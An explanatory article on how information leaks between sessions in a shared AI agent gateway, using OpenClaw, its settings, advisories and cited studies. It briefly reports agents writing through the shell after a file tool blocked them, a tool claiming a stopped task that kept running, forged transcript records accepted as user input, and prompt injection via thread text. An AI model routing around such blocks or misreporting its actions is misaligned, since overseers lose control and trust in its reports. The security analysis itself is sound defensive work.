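# How information leaks between sessions when one gateway serves many isolated agents

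## How a gateway dispatches messages to separate agents

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and continues until it has an answer. Many agent systems put a second program, the gateway, in front of the agents. The gateway runs all the time, holds the connections to messaging services such as Slack and Telegram, and passes each incoming message to one of several agents. Engineers call this layout hub-and-spoke, with the gateway as the hub. It lets people reach their agents from apps they already use, and lets the operator keep settings, passwords and records in one place.

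Conversations can also get mixed up in that one place. A session is a continuing conversation with its own history, and people tend to assume that what they write in one session stays there. A leak path is any route by which state from one session reaches another. Stored history, long-term memory, installed instructions and saved logins can each become a leak path, even when every agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

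OpenClaw, an open-source assistant created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, is a well-known system of this kind. According to ppaolo's *OpenClaw Architecture, Explained*, it began as a weekend script for relaying WhatsApp messages and within eight weeks had more than 180,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Alice, Bob and two agents

Suppose a small firm runs one OpenClaw gateway on one machine. The gateway has two bridges, which connect it to outside services. One leads to the firm's Slack workspace and the other to a Telegram bot. The gateway serves two agents. The office agent books rooms and manages calendars, and the finance agent handles invoices and payroll.

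Alice does the accounts. She talks to the finance agent in the Slack channel #finance and to the office agent by Slack direct message. Bob doesn't work on finance and writes only to the office agent, mostly over Telegram from his phone. On Monday Alice tells the office agent that she will be at the hospital on Thursday morning and asks it to keep the time free. On Tuesday Bob asks the same agent to find him an hour with Alice this week.

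### The path of Bob's message

Bob's message first reaches the Telegram bridge. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single long-lived gateway on each host owns all the messaging connections. The bridge converts each message into a standard form with sender, body, attachments and platform details. Voice notes also become text at this stage, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. The gateway then checks whether Bob may write to the bot. The gateway owns both the connection and the bridge credential (the token it uses to log in to Telegram), and nothing is private to an agent yet.

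Next the gateway picks an agent by fixed rules, without involving the model. The operator writes bindings, which map people, rooms or whole services to agents. Under OpenClaw's *Channel routing*, the more specific binding takes precedence, so a binding for a particular room overrides one for a Slack workspace, which overrides one for everything on Slack. In the firm, one binding sends #finance to the finance agent, and two broad ones send all other Slack and Telegram traffic to the office agent.

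The gateway also gives each message a session key, which determines the session it belongs to. A message in #finance gets a key containing the names of the agent, the service and the room. Bob's direct message gets the key `agent:office:main`. Alice's message on Monday got the same key, even though she used a different service, because OpenClaw puts all direct messages to an agent into that agent's main session unless a setting is changed. Each agent has its own workspace, which is a folder of instructions and notes, and its own database of sessions. The finance agent's records are therefore in a different file from the office agent's, but Alice and Bob share one history because their direct messages both go to the office agent's main session.

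The agent runtime then assembles the prompt, calls the model and runs tools for one turn, or one pass from message to reply. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* compares the gateway to a traffic controller and the runtime to a worker. The comparison fits their roles but can suggest more separation than there is. OpenClaw can run several "isolated" agents inside one gateway process, separated by their files, model provider logins and session stores. Turns within a session run one at a time, so if Alice's request were still running, Bob's would have to wait.

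A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each prompt must contain everything the model needs. The steps in OpenClaw's *Agent loop* include loading a snapshot of the installed skills (packages of written instructions for particular tasks), fetching the workspace files, and building the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists operating instructions, a persona, a file about the user, a long-term memory file, tool descriptions, and guidance on loading skills when a task calls for them as parts of this text. The list of those skills is called the skill catalogue. Workspace files alone can take up 60,000 characters under the default limits, and the conversation history adds to that.

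The finished prompt is private to Bob's turn, but most of what goes into it is shared. Everyone whose messages carry the key `agent:office:main` shares the history, and the instructions and memory come from the agent's workspace, so they can appear in its other sessions too. Plugins, which are code that the operator loads into the gateway process itself, are also shared. OpenClaw lets plugins intervene at certain points, including just after the session history has loaded, when a plugin can insert its own text into the prompt.

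The model then reads Bob's question with Alice's message about the hospital a little above it. It may call a tool, such as a calendar. If the operator has turned the sandbox on, commands and file operations run inside it, and a running command and its temporary files are about as private as anything on the path. But according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default, and commands run on the gateway's own machine without approval.

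Finally, the gateway returns the reply to Telegram, where the question came from, and writes the exchange to the transcript, the stored record of the session's messages and tool calls. To stop two runs from garbling the transcript, OpenClaw has each run register a claim on the session, and the database rejects writes from a run that a newer one has replaced. This check doesn't restrict whose messages the transcript contains, so when Alice next writes to the office agent, her turn will load Bob's question as part of the history.

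### Why a sandbox around the runtime does not isolate the prompt

One remedy is to run the agent's tools in a container. OpenClaw's default container profile gives them no network access, a read-only system disk and an unprivileged user account. If the firm switched it on for the office agent, a shell command run on Bob's behalf could no longer open the finance agent's database on the host, unless the operator had made the database's folder available inside the container.

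Alice's hospital visit still reaches the model. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists tool execution and an optional browser, but excludes the gateway process. The gateway is allowed to read the history, and it places that history in the prompt. No command inside the sandbox has to open a forbidden file, so the sandbox has nothing to block. The answer then leaves through the usual reply route, which the sandbox does not control either.

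Moving the work to another computer does not help with this, because the gateway still chooses the context. OpenClaw can host a session on a node, a second machine paired with the gateway. The node supplies facts about itself, such as its operating system and the path of its working folder, but the gateway selects the instructions, persona files, skills, memory guidance and conversation. With cloud workers, a disposable machine does the work. It holds no standing login for a model provider, keeps no copy of the transcript and sends even its model calls through the gateway. This is strong containment, but the gateway still sends the worker a window of context for every turn, and if Alice's message is in that window, the worker will process it.

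When a direct message from outside joins the main session, OpenClaw derives a second key for it, one per account, and uses this key to choose the sandbox and the tool policy. The main session's key still determines what goes into the prompt, so Bob's turn can run under tighter restrictions than the operator's own turns while loading exactly the same history.

Running the entire installation, gateway included, inside a virtual machine protects Alice even less. OpenClaw's developers point out, in a comparison with a rival system, Hermes Agent, that this setup protects the host from the application but does not separate the application's parts from each other.

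### Disclosure and contamination

If the office agent tells Bob that Alice is at the hospital on Thursday, the leak is a disclosure, meaning that information belonging to one session reaches another. This case is extreme because the gateway has stored Alice's and Bob's conversations under a single key, although each thought their conversation was theirs alone. Disclosure can also happen between sessions that the gateway keeps separate, for example if a reply to Bob included a salary from #finance.

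The other kind of leak is contamination, in which one session's state changes what another session does, even if no secret comes out. Suppose the firm has given Alice and Bob separate sessions. Alice tells the office agent to keep Thursdays clear of meetings from now on, and the agent saves this in its memory file. A week later Bob asks for a room on Thursday and gets one on Friday. The reply looks ordinary and tells him nothing about Alice, so he could notice the leak only by comparing it with the reply he would have received if Alice had never written. If the agent also explained why it chose Friday, it would reveal Alice's instruction, and the leak would be of both kinds.

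In these cases, the system accidentally combined a reasonable instruction from Alice with a reasonable question from Bob. An attacker can use the same leak path on purpose. Bob might ask the office agent for everything it has on Alice, or somebody might post text in a Slack thread worded so that the model treats it as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The person who posts that text does not need permission to write to the bot. In its security guide of May 2026, OpenClaw distinguishes between who may trigger an agent, which the allowlist controls, and whose words the agent sees. Quoted replies and thread history go into the prompt as received unless the operator sets a filter, so a message from Bob can include a stranger's text.

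The seriousness of a leak path depends on whether leaks happen by accident or through an attack. A path that leaks once in a thousand ordinary requests may be tolerable among colleagues. But an attacker will reword the request a thousand times, or find the one wording that works every time, so the accident rate is a poor measure of the risk from an attack.

### One gateway, one trust boundary

A trust boundary encloses the parties that a system's designers assume trust one another. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 version) places the whole gateway inside one trust boundary. A gateway may serve one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Users who may be hostile to one another should not share a gateway, and a company that hosts several tenants (users or organisations that it has to keep apart) should give each its own. The operator can assign roles that limit what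 a teammate's connection can do, but the maintainers treat these roles as guardrails for collaboration and do not claim that they isolate tenants.

The same goes for the session key, which the maintainers call "a routing selector, not an authorization token". This contradicts ppaolo, who in early 2026 described OpenClaw's sessions as security boundaries because each type of session can have its own permissions and sandbox rules. Those rules do restrict what a turn can do, but the key that selects them is only a label and does not verify who sent the request.

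By default, an agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the sessions of every agent on the gateway, including other people's transcripts. On the firm's gateway, the office agent could fetch the payroll discussion from #finance while working for Bob. The maintainers close reports that present this default, on its own, as a vulnerability. They describe most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked" rather than as exotic attacks.

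OpenClaw has these defaults because it is designed as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. Someone who starts a conversation on Slack and continues it on Telegram wants a single conversation, so by default, OpenClaw gives personal agents what it describes as one rolling conversation across all direct-message services, with group activity and background work flowing into it. Every default that exposes Alice in the firm would be convenient for her if she were the only user. ppaolo attributes the rule of one gateway per host to WhatsApp's protocol, which allows only a single device, so two gateways would interfere with each other. OpenClaw's guide to sessions calls the shared history fine for a single user but tells operators to isolate direct messages once more than one person can write to the agent.

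Many operators will take that step, and the project now encourages teams to share a gateway, with sessions that colleagues can open and take over from each other. The May 2026 guide accepts a company-wide agent as long as all its users belong to the same trust boundary and the agent handles only business. Alice and Bob would probably meet the first condition, since they are colleagues and neither means the other any harm, but Alice still has good reason to keep her hospital visit and the payroll from Bob. In the trust model, trust means only that nobody inside the boundary will attack, which doesn't entitle everyone inside to know everything. The documentation treats attacks between users as out of scope and leaves leaks between well-meaning colleagues to the operator's settings. According to the same guide, giving each user separate sessions and memory helps privacy but does not give each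 user separate authority over the host. Even in his own session, Bob would still be directing the same office agent as Alice, with the same tools and logins.

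## Conversation history: how messages are assigned to sessions and who can read them

On the firm's gateway, Alice's words can enter Bob's turn in two ways. The gateway may load them as part of his history when his message arrives, or his agent may look them up in another session while it works on his request. OpenClaw controls these with separate settings, so an operator who changes only the first still leaves Bob's agent able to look up Alice's words.

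### How the gateway builds a session key

The gateway builds a session key from details of the incoming message. A message in #finance gets a key such as `agent:finance:slack:channel:c42`. According to OpenClaw's *Session Management* (February 2026), a topic within a Telegram forum adds its own suffix to the key, and a scheduled job gets a key made from its job ID. Room keys leave out the sender, so everyone in #finance shares one history. This rarely exposes anything, because they can all read the room anyway.

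For direct messages, the operator uses the `dmScope` setting to choose what goes into the key. The value `main` leaves out the sender. `per-peer` includes the sender's ID, and `per-channel-peer` adds the service. `per-account-channel-peer` also adds the account on which the gateway received the message, which would matter if the firm ran two Telegram bots.

Suppose Alice and Bob each write to the office agent on both services. Alice's ID is `ua1` on Slack and `7001` on Telegram, and Bob's are `ub2` and `7002`. The table gives the key for each sender on each service, without the shared prefix `agent:office:`. It uses the newer spelling `direct`, from it-huset's third-party guide *Session Management*, where the February documentation has `dm`.

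| `dmScope` | Alice, Slack | Alice, Telegram | Bob, Slack | Bob, Telegram | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | `main` | `main` | `main` | `main` | 1 |
| `per-peer` | `direct:ua1` | `direct:7001` | `direct:ub2` | `direct:7002` | 4 |
| `per-peer` with identity links | `direct:alice` | `direct:alice` | `direct:bob` | `direct:bob` | 2 |
| `per-channel-peer` | `slack:direct:ua1` | `telegram:direct:7001` | `slack:direct:ub2` | `telegram:direct:7002` | 4 |
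| `per-account-channel-peer` | `slack:default:direct:ua1` | `telegram:default:direct:7001` | `slack:default:direct:ub2` | `telegram:default:direct:7002` | 4 |

`per-peer` gives a person one session across services only where the services use the same ID for that person, such as a phone number. Slack and Telegram use different IDs for Alice, so by itself the setting gives her two sessions. To join them, the operator can write identity links, a list that maps several IDs to one name. If the list has both of Alice's IDs under `alice`, the gateway puts that name into the key in place of either ID, and her two conversations become one.

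According to the February documentation, identity links also join services under the two longer settings. But the key formats on the same page still contain the service, so Alice would get two different keys, `slack:direct:alice` and `telegram:direct:alice`. An operator who relies on links there can check the actual keys with `openclaw sessions --json`.

The gateway applies the list of links as written, so if Bob's Telegram ID is listed under `alice` by mistake, he gets her history. A sender ID identifies an account rather than a person, so no value of `dmScope` separates two people who write from the same office phone.

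### "What were we talking about?"

Suppose the firm's gateway has `dmScope` set to `main`. On Monday Alice tells the office agent over Slack about her hospital appointment. An hour later Bob asks it on Telegram, "What were we talking about?" Both messages carry the key `agent:office:main`, so the prompt contains one conversation whose latest topic is the appointment, and the model will reasonably reply that they were discussing it. OpenClaw uses nearly the same example to warn operators. The leak involves no attack and no tool call, so a log of tool calls would not reveal it.

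With any of the other three values, and no faulty link, Bob's key points to a history of his own messages and the agent's replies to him. When he asks the same question, the agent answers about his own affairs.

Resets limit how long the exposure lasts. The gateway can start a fresh session under the same key, and according to OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation, it does so by default at 4 a.m. every day. With that reset, Alice's Monday message would have dropped out of the prompt by the time Bob wrote on Tuesday, although notes the agent had saved to long-term memory could still be there. Turning off the daily reset to keep a conversation going also prolongs the exposure. The reset doesn't erase the transcript, so an agent given the ID of a retained message can still reopen the part of the conversation from before the reset.

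The default is still `main`, but not every new gateway uses it. In its September 2026 documentation, OpenClaw labels `main` the "config default", meaning the value that applies when the configuration file doesn't set one. In early 2026, OpenClaw changed its command-line setup to write `per-channel-peer` into the file if the operator had not chosen a value, and recorded this as a breaking change. Two gateways running the same version could therefore treat Alice and Bob differently, depending on whether someone used that setup or wrote the file by hand. The command `openclaw security audit` recommends isolation when it detects direct messages from several people.

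### What happens when code treats the key as permission

Session keys are easy to guess. Anyone who knows the naming scheme can write out `agent:office:main`, and Alice's colleagues can see her Slack ID. So the gateway has to check a caller's rights even when the caller supplies a valid key.

In March 2026 the maintainers found that one route into the gateway lacked part of that check. A program can fetch a transcript over HTTP by putting the session key in the address, as in `/sessions/:sessionKey/history`. According to GitHub's *GHSA-5JVJ-HXMH-6H6J* (2026), the gateway verified that the caller had a valid access token but not that the token carried `operator.read`, the permission to read conversations. The equivalent request over WebSocket, a connection that stays open for many messages, did require it. Someone without the permission could therefore read a conversation over HTTP by supplying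 its session key. Version 2026.3.25 fixed the flaw, which had affected every earlier version.

GitLab's *GHSA-5jvj-hxmh-6h6j* (2026) classifies the flaw as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", a common bug in which the software lets a caller choose a record without checking whether they are allowed to access it. GitHub rates the flaw's severity as moderate, while OSV's *CVE-2026-35657* (2026) rates it as high. Their scores differ only on loss of confidentiality, which GitHub rates as low and OSV as high. High seems more appropriate for a transcript that contains the firm's payroll.

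Since the repair, callers have to declare their permissions, and the gateway refuses anyone without `operator.read`. It still doesn't check whether a caller with that permission, such as Bob, may read a particular history. The maintainers reject reports that ask for this second check based only on the session key.

Other routes to the same sessions had similar gaps. Two days before the history advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-9p93-7j67-5pc2* (2026) disclosed that the HTTP route for ending a session treated any caller with a valid token as a possible administrator. This flaw let callers interfere with a session but not see its contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-41350* (2026) describes a tool that reports a session's status to an agent but ignored the operator's limits on which sessions the agent could see. The gateway needs an access check on every route to a session, and developers may omit that check whenever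 they add a route.

### Sessions that people share on purpose

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026 as version 2026.8.1, let several people work in the same session. According to its announcement, OpenClaw added this because its own developers wanted to hand tasks to one another but had no way to bring in a colleague without losing what the agent already knew. A shared session gives the colleague the existing conversation.

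The person who starts a session can make it Shared, Read-only, Suggest or Draft. Signed-in colleagues can take part in a Shared session, only read a Read-only one, and propose messages for others to accept in a Suggest one. A Draft doesn't appear in other people's lists, although administrators can still see it. According to OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* documentation from December 2026, the creator keeps control over sharing even after someone else becomes the session's owner, the person currently responsible for the work. The creator can also make a session public, which lets anyone with its address read the conversation so far and everything added later without signing in, though not the full results of tool calls. Turning off public access stops further reading but doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

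Sharing a session shares all of its messages, and people may forget how much it contains. Suppose Alice tells the office agent about the hospital, then asks it in the same session to book a train, and mentions Bob because he knows the travel rules. Under some role settings, picking his name from the list of people to mention him also makes him a member of the session. He can then read her earlier messages about the hospital, although she only needed his help with the train.

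Ownership can also cause contamination, because OpenClaw can load the personal instructions of a session's human owner on later turns, including turns that other participants start. If Alice owns the session and her instructions ask for meetings only in the afternoon, they may affect an answer to Bob. OpenClaw tells users not to keep secrets in these instructions.

OpenClaw describes ownership, visibility in the sidebar and presence indicators as "usability features, not security boundaries". Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that a session can briefly look available to someone who has lost access, until the page refreshes or the gateway rejects a request. It also reports that the browser app keeps part of the transcript unencrypted in the browser profile to start faster, which is a risk on a shared computer.

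### How agents read and message other sessions

During a turn, an agent can use tools to reach other sessions on its own. In OpenClaw's *Session tools* (October 2026), `sessions_list` lists sessions with their titles, owners and, on request, recent messages. `sessions_search` searches transcripts for words and returns matching excerpts, each with its session key. The agent can pass a key to `sessions_history` to read the conversation around the match.

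These tools can bypass the separation that `dmScope` creates. Suppose the firm has switched to `per-channel-peer`, so Bob's history contains none of Alice's messages. Bob asks the office agent when Alice is free this week. The calendar shows only a blocked morning, so the agent searches the other sessions for "Alice" and "Thursday", finds her message about the hospital and tells Bob why she is busy. OpenClaw's *Configuration* states that separating direct messages by sender does not restrict the session tools. The history tool removes text that looks like a password or token and cuts long passages, but it does not remove a sentence about a hospital appointment.

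`sessions_send` starts a turn in another session. The office agent could use it to get a payroll summary from the finance agent without reading any transcript. The request and the answer also go into the finance session's transcript, where they can influence later turns, so a single call can cause both disclosure and contamination. OpenClaw marks such messages as coming from another session and not from a user, but this helps only if the receiving model takes the mark into account. Operators can also let an agent send messages to another agent without letting it read the other agent's sessions, but according to OpenClaw, the receiving agent may still disclose data in its reply.

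How far the tools reach depends on a setting called `tools.sessions.visibility`. For Bob's Telegram session, with direct messages separated, its four values work out as follows:

| Visibility | What the office agent can reach while working for Bob |
|---|---|
| `self` | Bob's current session |
| `tree` | Bob's session and any that it has started |
| `agent` | Every session of the office agent, including Alice's |
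| `all` | The above and the finance agent's sessions, if cross-agent access is on |

The `agent` setting gives less privacy than its name may suggest, because Alice and Bob use the same agent. When a request comes from an agent's main session, `tree` covers all of that agent's sessions. With `dmScope` at `main`, Bob's direct messages arrive in the main session, so `tree` is narrow for him only if the operator has separated the direct messages.

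A second setting, `tools.agentToAgent`, controls access between agents and can limit it to a list of names. Both the agent requesting access and the agent that holds the session must be on the list. An empty list allows every agent. Deleting an agent also removes its name from the list, so deleting the last listed agent opens access to all remaining agents. OpenClaw advises operators to check the list after deleting an agent.

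By default, a sandboxed session can use these tools to reach only the sessions it has started, even if visibility is set to `all`, but agents outside the sandbox can still read its transcript. If the firm sandboxes only the office agent, Bob can no longer get payroll data through that agent's session tools, but the finance agent can still read everything he and Alice have told the office agent. The tools do hide incognito sessions from every other session, though Help Net Security notes that the gateway's operator can still watch them live.

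Like OpenClaw, Hermes Agent supports searching across conversations. It keeps the conversations from all its messaging platforms in one database with full-text search, according to Nous Research's *Sessions*.

### How the default widened during 2026

In February 2026 the project treated the session tools' wide access as a flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) reported that the tools could reach more sessions than some operators intended, which could expose one user's transcript to another where users did not trust each other equally. The fix was the visibility setting, with `tree` as its default. Access to other agents' sessions still required a separate setting.

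Version 2026.8.2, which followed OpenClaw 2.0, relaxed this by letting an unsandboxed session work with all other sessions of the same agent by default, including those retained from scheduled jobs. Then *v2026.9.2* changed the default from `agent` to `all` and turned on access between agents. The stated reason was that agents could now cooperate without the operator first enabling two settings. Within about seven months, the default had expanded from a session and its offshoots to the whole gateway.

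The change also affected existing installations. The upgrade kept any narrower value an operator had written into the configuration, but if the operator had left the setting out, perhaps because the old default was suitable, it gave agents access to other agents' conversations, including other users' transcripts. The release notes warned about this near the top and advised operators of shared gateways to review their settings before upgrading, but the wider access took effect whether or not an operator read them.

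### Is wide access a vulnerability?

The maintainers see wide access as a consequence of having one trust boundary per gateway, and OpenClaw's security policy says it is expected that one operator can see another's data on the same gateway. The defaults for running commands support their position, because someone who can steer an unsandboxed agent may be able to open the database directly. Narrowing `sessions_search` would do little to stop that person, and calling the wide default a vulnerability might lead operators to believe that narrowing it makes a shared gateway safe for hostile users.

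The United Nations University (UNU) calls OpenClaw's single-user design correct for a personal assistant but a security failure at the scale of an organisation. It says the most direct risk is that the default session mode puts all conversations into one context, exposing one user's history, files and API keys to another. This is too sweeping, because rooms have their own histories and one setting separates direct messages. But UNU's figures date from April 2026, before the default that opened every agent's transcripts to every other agent.

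The February advisory is probably the critics' best evidence, because the project then counted transcripts crossing between users as a security problem. The maintainers can answer that they also called it mainly a configuration issue at the time and rated the practical risk as low in trusted environments. That answer is consistent with their trust model, but it doesn't explain why a cautious default should be replaced with a wider one on gateways that colleagues share.

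The maintainers have the better argument when the threat is a determined attacker, but their argument is weaker for accidents. A model trying to explain a gap in Alice's calendar will readily use a search tool that OpenClaw provides, but is much less likely to look for a database file with shell commands. A narrow default would prevent many such disclosures, though people who want their agents to cooperate would need an extra setting. Currently, the firm has to separate its direct messages and also set visibility to `self` or `tree`. The security audit may not prompt the firm to change the visibility setting, because it lists the wide default on an ordinary gateway with several agents as information and issues a warning only when it finds signs that the users do not all trust one another.

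## What sandboxes and separate gateways isolate, and what sub-agents still inherit

Suppose the firm has separated its direct messages and narrowed its session tools, so Alice's messages no longer reach Bob through the conversation history. Alice sends the office agent her hospital letter as a PDF and asks it to file the letter and update her calendar. The agent saves the PDF to disk. Who can open it there depends on how the operator has separated the agents from one another, not on either of those settings. The table lists six levels of separation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

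| Level | What it stops | What stays shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context window | The earlier conversation entering the prompt | Files, memory, tools and logins | Someone has to explain the task again |
| Separate workspace | One agent loading another's notes and instructions | Any folder a shell command can open | Duplicate files and instructions |
| Separate operating-system user | Commands reading another user's private files | The machine and its network | Accounts and file permissions to maintain |
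| Container per agent | Commands reaching the host or another agent's container | Files, among all sessions of that agent | Memory and container images |
| Container per session | Commands finding files from other conversations | The gateway, the agent's memory and its skills | Many containers, and files that don't carry over |
| Gateway per tenant | Shared history, memory, plugins and bridges | The host, its administrators and any reused accounts | A full installation for each tenant |

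### Fresh prompts, folders and user accounts

A fresh context window keeps the text of Alice's letter out of Bob's prompt, but the office agent works in the same folder for both of them. If Bob asks which documents came in this week, the agent can list the folder and open the PDF of Alice's letter.

Separate workspaces stop the finance agent from loading the office agent's notes, but a shell command can still reach them, because unsandboxed agents on one gateway run under the same user account and can open each other's folders by path. Some systems add a check to the tool that reads and writes files. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such checks on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which an operating system's kernel runs with full privileges. The paper argues that coding agents have taken over much of an operating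 system's work, such as managing files and processes, without most of its protections.

Each run used a new container with no route to the internet. In scripted runs, a fixed script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed whether the software would block an action regardless of what a model decided. In other runs, gpt-6.1-sol chose the actions, usually in five runs per condition. The researchers judged the results from the container's files and processes because the tools' output was unreliable. For example, one tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent software had refused to run.

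Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the workspace, even in the mode that bypasses approvals. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell instead, four times after the file tool had blocked it. Codex CLI's stricter modes use a sandbox enforced by the kernel, while Claude Code's stricter modes ask the user for approval. In bypass mode, a shell command could write outside the workspace under all three. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI also checked for internal addresses, but the shell could reach an internal host under every agent.

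All of these checks are code, though some cover only one tool. No code enforces a system prompt rule such as "stay in this folder." The model reads the rule in the same input as web pages and files that may contain contrary instructions, and nothing blocks the action if the model follows those instead. Li and colleagues conclude from the design that such rules can't enforce a policy, but they did not measure how often models break them.

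The model often behaved well even when no code forced it to. When something else changed a file while the agent was working, the model preserved that change in all 99 valid runs, although only Claude Code's own write tool checks for such conflicts. This is reassuring about accidents, but it may not hold under attack, because an attacker would try to change how the model behaves.

When each agent runs as a separate operating-system user, the kernel checks the agent's access, including access through the shell. These checks also protect environment variables, where programs often keep API keys. Under all three coding agents, a process could read the environment variables of another process run by the same user. When asked to read a secret this way, the model printed the value in 9 of 15 runs.

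On OpenClaw, giving each agent its own user account would normally mean running a separate gateway for each. The operator could also use OpenClaw's SSH sandbox to run each agent's commands under its own account, but the shared gateway would still assemble every agent's prompts.

### Containers for agents and for sessions

When an operator turns on the sandbox, OpenClaw creates one container per agent by default. The finance agent's commands can then no longer open Alice's letter, but commands from Bob's session with the office agent still can, because his session and Alice's share a container. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the gateway also copies incoming attachments into the sandbox's working folder, so the letter would be there even if the agent had never saved it.

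Setting `scope` to `session` gives each conversation its own container and folder, which keeps Bob's commands from reaching the letter. A third value, `shared`, puts all sandboxed sessions into one container, which OpenClaw describes as "no cross-session isolation".

Another setting, `workspaceAccess`, can undo the separation. Its default, `none`, gives the container its own folder. With `rw`, OpenClaw mounts the agent's real workspace in the container with write access. Alice's and Bob's sessions then have separate containers but use the same folder, so each can read and change the other's files. With `ro`, commands can read the agent's workspace but not change it, which prevents contamination through those files but still allows disclosure.

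Operators can deliberately weaken the isolation further by mounting extra host folders in a container or allowing certain commands to run outside the sandbox. OpenClaw blocks some dangerous folders by default, such as the one that usually holds SSH keys. Commands in the sandbox don't inherit the gateway's environment variables, so an operator may add an API key to the container for a skill that needs one. Every session that uses the container can then probably read the key, as can anyone with access to Docker, the software that runs the containers.

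The default limits are 1 GB of memory and one processor per container, so thirty busy conversations could take up to 30 GB of memory. Separate folders are also less convenient. Alice's Telegram session can't open a file she sent over Slack unless identity links join her two accounts.

### What a parent hands to a sub-agent

An agent can start a sub-agent to do part of a job. In OpenClaw, the sub-agent gets its own session and, by default, a clean transcript. The parent describes the job in a task text, and its model can copy anything from its prompt into that text. Suppose Alice asks the office agent to move her Thursday meetings, and it starts a sub-agent with the instruction "Find new times for these meetings, because Alice is at the hospital on Thursday." The sub-agent now has information about her hospital visit, although it needed only the hours when she is free.

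The parent can also pass on its whole transcript. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents*, from release 2026.5.7, calls this a fork and recommends it only for work that depends on the conversation so far. A sub-agent attached to a chat thread gets a fork by default. IBM documents a similar choice for its assistant, whose subagents don't see the parent's conversation unless the assistant turns on `fork_context`.

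The files and skills a sub-agent can access depend on which agent's ID it uses, normally the parent's. If each agent has one container, the sub-agent's commands run in the parent's container and can read the same files, including Alice's letter, as well as the skills that OpenClaw copies there. Starting the sub-agent with a fresh transcript therefore isolates it much less than giving it a fresh container would.

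OpenClaw gives sub-agents the agent's usual tool policy, minus the session tools. Newer documentation says sub-agents don't get message tools by default either. A sandboxed parent can't start an unsandboxed sub-agent. These restrictions go further than those Li and colleagues found in the coding agents. In all 45 runs, those sub-agents could write outside the workspace exactly when their parents could. A parent with broad permissions in those systems therefore passes on all of its file access, even when it delegates a small job.

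Logins are harder to separate. OpenClaw looks up a sub-agent's stored logins by agent ID, then adds the main agent's as a fallback. If the finance agent has no login of its own for a model provider, its sub-agent can use the main agent's. According to the same release, fully isolated logins for each agent are "not supported yet", and newer documentation still describes a shared set of logins as a fallback. Removing a login from one agent's store may therefore not end that agent's access.

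### What a sub-agent returns

When a sub-agent finishes, the gateway sends the parent the sub-agent's last visible reply, or cleaned-up tool output if there was no reply. It also sends a status, usage figures, the session key and the path to the transcript. The gateway bases the status on how the run ended, so a sub-agent can't have a failed run reported as a success by writing that it succeeded. The reply can contain anything the sub-agent has read.

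Suppose Bob asks for an hour with Alice, and the office agent sends a sub-agent to search the files for her availability. The sub-agent opens the hospital letter and reports that she has a scan on Thursday. The report enters Bob's session, where later turns can load it even if the agent never mentions the scan in its answer. A sub-agent could also contaminate Bob's session by copying an instruction from a malicious web page into its report.

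The parent normally rewrites the sub-agent's report before anyone sees it, so it can leave out private details. But when a user starts a sub-agent by command and the parent's final turn fails or produces no visible text, OpenClaw can send the sub-agent's result directly to the chat. OpenClaw also keeps the sub-agent's transcript after the job ends, even with the `delete` cleanup option. By default, it archives the session after an hour and renames the transcript file.

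The sender of a report can also be uncertain. Li and colleagues had sub-agents write a false sender label into their reports. Claude Code rewrote the label, and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a format that marked it as data, but in Codex CLI the false label looked just like a real one. The researchers did not test whether it misled the parent's model.

Saved sessions have a similar weakness. When the researchers added a correctly formatted forged record to a transcript and resumed the session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user in all 24 runs. Anyone who can edit a transcript can therefore insert messages that these agents treat as the user's. The resumed sessions did not inherit the old permission mode. In Claude Code, a scheduled task persisted but did not run during the 200-second test. Notes in memory files also carried over to later sessions under all three agents,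 and user-level notes appeared in every project.

Stopping a task may not end its access either. Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task correctly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one.

These tests covered specific versions of three coding agents and did not include OpenClaw. Most real-model results come from only five runs per condition, and a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The scripted runs are stronger evidence about what the software permits, because they don't depend on a model's choices.

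### How much agents pass to one another

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, measured how often agents share more than a task requires. They wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task came with 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but the agent needed only three. They ran each task on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in the final answer, a message between the agents or their shared memory.

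| Where an unneeded field appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Delegation reduced leaks in final answers but exposed more data inside the system. In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer contained no leak, but a message or the shared memory did. The researchers describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss, which understates their result. Only 68.9% of runs leaked, so such an audit would miss about 60% of the runs with leaks.

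Their definition of a leak is strict. An extra field may do no harm if a worker serves the same user as the coordinator and nobody else can read the worker's messages. On a shared gateway the extra field is more serious, because the worker's transcript stays on disk and other sessions may be able to search it.

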